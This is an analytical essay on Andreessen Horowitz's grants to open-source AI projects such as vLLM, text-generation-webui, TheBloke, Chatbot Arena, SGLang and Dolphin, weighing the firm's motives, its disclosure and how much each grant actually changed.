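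Andreessen denied owning any GOAT and described the money as a "personal" research grant without conditions. No evidence contradicts him on either point. But a16z did not keep much distance from the affair. Horowitz and Andreessen discussed it on the firm's podcast that month (*Truth Terminal*, 2024). The episode's description calls the bot autonomous and links the money to the bot's "ambition to launch its own token", though it correctly credits an anonymous developer with creating GOAT.

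The Defiant's *GOAT Token Sparks Innovation in the Memecoin Trenches* quoted Andreessen saying on the podcast that this might be the first example of AI and crypto converging, and reported that the coin rose another 75% in the day after the release. Memecoin prices are erratic, so the podcast may not have caused the whole rise. a16z is one of the largest investors in cryptocurrency, so Andreessen had an interest in the subject whether or not he owned GOAT.

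The program's own grant to Ayrey, for work on "AI autonomy and cultural influence", came in June 2025, eight months after GOAT appeared, so it can't have paid for anything in the 2024 episode. People understandably confuse the two gifts, because a founder of the firm gave the first and called it a grant, the firm publicized it, and a year later the firm's grant program funded the same person for much the same project. The uncertainty about Midha's grants to LMArena is similar. Money from a16z could come through the program, through a partner's own project or from a founder personally, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

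### Whether the motive matters

The grants can do good even if a16z makes them out of self-interest. Its motives don't affect how fast vLLM runs, and a developer may not care why someone else pays the computing bill. Much of the benefit is also permanent. Because nobody can revoke an open-source license, the code already published stays free even if Inferact fails or reserves its best new features for paying customers. Bornstein and Radovanovic promised that recipients could work without pressure to generate financial returns, but they did not say that a16z expected to gain nothing.

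The firm's interests may also have influenced which projects it chose. A firm invested in many AI startups has more reason to fund inference engines and fine-tuning tools than work that mainly protects the public, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. Some of the 2025 grants, like the one to Janus, have no obvious commercial use, so self-interest can't explain the whole list. But a16z is not known to have published its selection criteria or the names of applicants it turned down, so it is hard to say how far its interests shaped the rest.

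a16z has been inconsistent in disclosing its earlier grants when it invests in recipients' companies. It mentioned the grant when it invested in Inferact but not when it invested in LMArena, whose value depends on people trusting its rankings. The firm could largely fix this by publishing the size of each grant and noting in the list of recipients when it invests in one of their companies.

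## What the funded projects went on to do, and how much the grants explain

Several of the projects a16z funded became very successful, but a grant deserves credit only for its additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without it. If a project has 100,000 users and would have had 95,000 without a grant, the grant accounts for 5,000 of them. Nobody can observe the 95,000, so an evaluator has to estimate it, usually by following similar projects that received no grant.

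Nobody seems to have tried to measure how much the a16z grants contributed to what the projects did later. The firm's three announcements don't mention the grant amounts, the selection criteria or any plans for checking the results, and no outside evaluation has turned up. Bornstein and Radovanovic wrote that the December 2023 recipients were "building critical pieces of the open source AI stack". If so, many of them probably had good prospects anyway, and their later success is weak evidence that the money made a difference.

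Other programs give a rough idea of how much a16z probably paid. In 2023, AI Grant offered between $10,000 and $100,000 per open-source project. It had made more than 30 grants since 2017, while a16z made 23 in under two years. Mozilla's awards of up to $100,000 came with a 12-week program, and Mozilla took no equity, according to its *Community at our Core*. Meta's *Fostering Innovation and Economic Opportunity* announced over $1.5 million for ten recipients, or about $150,000 each, but only for work that used Meta's Llama models, such as a hurricane-warning app in Mexico. If a16z paid similar amounts, one grant would support a single developer for anywhere from a month or two to a year.

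### What became of five recipients

| Recipient and grant | Before the grant | Later record | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, August 2023 | Released in June 2023 | Over 400,000 GPUs and 2,000 contributors by January 2026 | Sequoia, three other cash donors, 20 computing sponsors |
| text-generation-webui, August 2023 | Begun in December 2022 | Still in development in 2026 | Patreon |
| TheBloke, August 2023 | A leading source of compressed models | Newest listed uploads date from January 2024 | Patreon, Ko-fi, Massed Compute |
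| LMSys (Chatbot Arena), December 2023 | Launched in May 2023 | Over 1 million monthly users in 2024 | Sequoia, free credits from AI developers |
| SGLang, June 2025 | Already processing trillions of tokens a day | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs by May 2026 | The 2023 LMSys grant, which two of its developers shared |

All five had found users before a16z paid them, so none is a case of the firm rescuing an unknown project.

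text-generation-webui depends heavily on one person. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source code, counted 4,742 commits (saved changes to the code) by early 2026, of which oobabooga had made 3,733, or 79%. In the latest year a single developer, almost certainly oobabooga, made about 93% of them. There were 919 commits that year, compared with an average of about 1,700 a year before that. The project later changed its name to TextGen, and a release listing, *github oobabooga/textgen v3.9*, shows that it had reached version 4.9 by about May 2026. Star History's *oobabooga/textgen* recorded 47,700 stars on November 1, 2026 and no new code that week, but a quiet week does not mean that the project has ended.

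oobabooga expected the grant to free up time, and time is what a project like this runs on. The grant could therefore have had a large effect in 2023 and 2024. It is unlikely to have paid for all the work since, and oobabooga also raises money on Patreon. Comparing the number of commits just before and after August 2023 would be a start, but Meta had released Llama 2 that July, which gave every developer of such tools more to do with or without a grant.

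TheBloke's uploads stopped much sooner. The newest models Hugging Face lists for TheBloke are dated January 31, 2024, five months after a16z announced the grant. TheBloke is not known to have explained why the uploads stopped, so the date is not evidence for or against the grant.

Around the time of the grant, maddes8cht described TheBloke in *theBloke's Impact* as the unofficial go-to source for compressed models and praised the speed and documentation of the work. As demand grew and special requests took longer, maddes8cht started compressing models based on Falcon, another open-weight model, at home. TheBloke's time was scarce, which is a good reason to pay for more of it, but a volunteer with limited equipment could take over part of the job. Even with a16z's support, TheBloke was still asking for donations in *Mistral 7B v0.1 GGUF* and hoped to move into training, so the grant had not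 paid for all the time TheBloke could have used.

It is also hard to divide the credit for that compressed version of Mistral 7B. Mistral AI trained the model. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, introduced the GGUF file format, and AI Grant gave money to someone else who worked on it. TheBloke made the files with support from a16z and donations from readers. Several of these contributions were probably necessary, so if each funder claimed everything that depended on its money, the same model would be counted several times.

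SGLang's public figures barely show what changed after the 2025 grant. When Radovanovic and Bornstein announced the award, they already described SGLang as "powering trillions of tokens daily" (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Eleven months later, the Business Wire release that launched RadixArk contained the same claim. SGLang's own figure is over 400,000 GPUs. The project may have grown a great deal in those months, but "trillions" could mean anything from two trillion to hundreds of trillions. The LMSys grant had more room to make a difference, since it reached Sheng and Zheng in the year that SGLang began.

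### vLLM with and without the grant

vLLM has the best-documented history of any recipient, and some of the most impressive numbers. In January 2026 Bornstein and colleagues wrote that it was running on more than 400,000 GPUs at any given moment "that we know of", with over 2,000 contributors and more than 50 core developers. These figures come from a firm that was announcing its investment in the developers' company, and it did not explain how it counted. Conference slides from vLLM later in 2026 put the number of GPUs above 500,000. Even if both counts are somewhat generous, vLLM is plainly one of the most widely used pieces of AI software.

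Work on vLLM started well before the grant. According to Sequoia, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley set up a demonstration of a large model in the summer of 2022 and found it "ridiculously slow". Two of them, Zhuohan Li and Woosuk Kwon, traced the problem to memory and devised a method called PagedAttention. A language model stores intermediate results for every request it is working on. Earlier engines typically reserved one long block of memory for each request, and much of it stayed empty. PagedAttention divides the memory into small pages and assigns them as a request grows, much as an operating system does for ordinary programs, so more requests fit on the same chip. The team released vLLM in June 2023, about two months before a16z announced the grant.

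Most of the evidence suggests that vLLM would have done well without the a16z grant. It solved an expensive problem just as demand for language models took off, and it came from a well-connected laboratory led by Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks. Other donors arrived within a year. vLLM's *Sponsors* lists five sources of cash, including a16z, and 20 of computing, including Nvidia, AMD, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS. Chipmakers and cloud companies had their own reasons to help, because they want popular software to run well on their hardware. Open Collective's *vLLM*, a public donation account, shows about $308,000 raised, including $100,000 each from Sequoia and the company Skywork AI. The account still held $205,000 in 2026, so the project was not short of small cash gifts by then.

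The best argument for the grant is that it came early. Sequoia reported that people at Berkeley made 90% of the contributions to vLLM in the fall of 2023 and only 25% a year later, so the project still relied on a few researchers when it received the grant. Most of the donations on its Open Collective account were also at least nine months away. Testing was expensive. By 2024 each test cost about $10 because the team had to check every change on several kinds of GPU, and part of Sequoia's fellowship paid for this testing.

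A grant of $100,000 (an assumed figure, equal to Sequoia's gift) would pay for 10,000 such tests. With one test per change, and the more than 800 proposed changes a month reported in the 2026 slides, the money would last about a year. There were far fewer changes in 2023, so even a modest grant could have covered the testing for some time. It is unclear whether the team spent a16z's money this way.

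a16z's most useful contribution may not have been money at all. Simon Mo, who became one of vLLM's leaders, told Sequoia that the first meetup, which a16z hosted, left him "even more excited" about the project because people had so many questions and so much enthusiasm. A university could have lent a room, though it might have drawn a different crowd.

Without the grant, vLLM would probably still have become a leading inference engine, perhaps a little later. During 2024, its contributors rose from 190 to 740 and its GitHub stars from 14,000 to 32,600 (vLLM, 2025). A single grant from the previous summer can't explain much of that growth. If vLLM had fallen behind, some users would have moved to SGLang or another engine, so AI users would have lost less than vLLM would have.

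A very small effect could have justified the grant's cost. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 400,000 GPUs cost about $19 million a day to run. If the grant had brought forward a 1% gain in efficiency by one day at that scale, users would have saved about $190,000, more than most comparable grants. There is no evidence that it did so, and most of the growth to that scale came long after 2023. Potential savings of this size also gave companies that rely on vLLM good reason to fund it themselves.

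### Why benchmark scores do not measure the grants

The two benchmark grants of June 2025 are harder to judge. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that this popular version of SWE-Bench had lost its value. This was because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

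In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive puzzles with no instructions. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported that people could solve all of the puzzles, while the most advanced models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

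Neither result shows whether the grant succeeded or failed. SWE-bench Verified dates from 2024, so its faulty tests predate a16z's funding. Its decline partly reflects heavy use, since developers had trained and tested so many models on public GitHub code. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that OpenAI's models improved, but the grant went to the people who wrote the puzzles and did not cause that improvement.

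Better evidence would be that the grant money let the SWE-Bench team repair its tests or write new ones, or that it helped ARC-AGI-3 come out earlier or with more puzzles. The money more plausibly helped ARC-AGI-3, which appeared nine months after the grant, but a16z did not say what the grant was for. Benchmarks also become less useful quickly, and their makers need new money every year or two, so a single grant may have less lasting value for a benchmark than for software that people keep using.

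### Where a small grant matters most

A small grant probably does the most good when one person's time or one bill is holding up the work and nobody else is about to pay. vLLM was held up in this way for a while in 2023, but others soon wanted to fund it. text-generation-webui is a better fit because oobabooga writes most of it, so a few extra months of oobabooga's time add a lot.

Chatbot Arena was in a similar position despite being famous. Sequoia reported that free credits covered hosting and running the models, but that the team lacked people for technical work and was often up until 4 a.m. The team did not want more than credits from the AI developers whose models it ranked, because it feared losing its independence. This was in 2024, after a16z's grant, which evidently had not solved the problem. Angelopoulos and Chiang said Sequoia's money did free them to finish important tasks.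 A second modest grant could apparently still help if it paid for labour and came from someone other than the companies whose models were being ranked.

The first Dolphin model, which Hartford credited a16z with making possible, is the clearest case of a16z paying a single bill. No other recipient is known to have claimed so strongly that their work depended on the grant. However, the claim rests only on Hartford's account, and Preemo's support suggests that a16z was not the only possible backer.

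If Hartford is right, the grant that drew the most criticism may also have made the most difference. a16z would then deserve more credit for Dolphin than for vLLM, and more of the blame for answers like those 404 Media obtained. The defence that uncensored models would have appeared anyway also applies to most of a16z's other grants and reduces the credit it can claim for them, because other people were also compressing models and building interfaces and inference engines.
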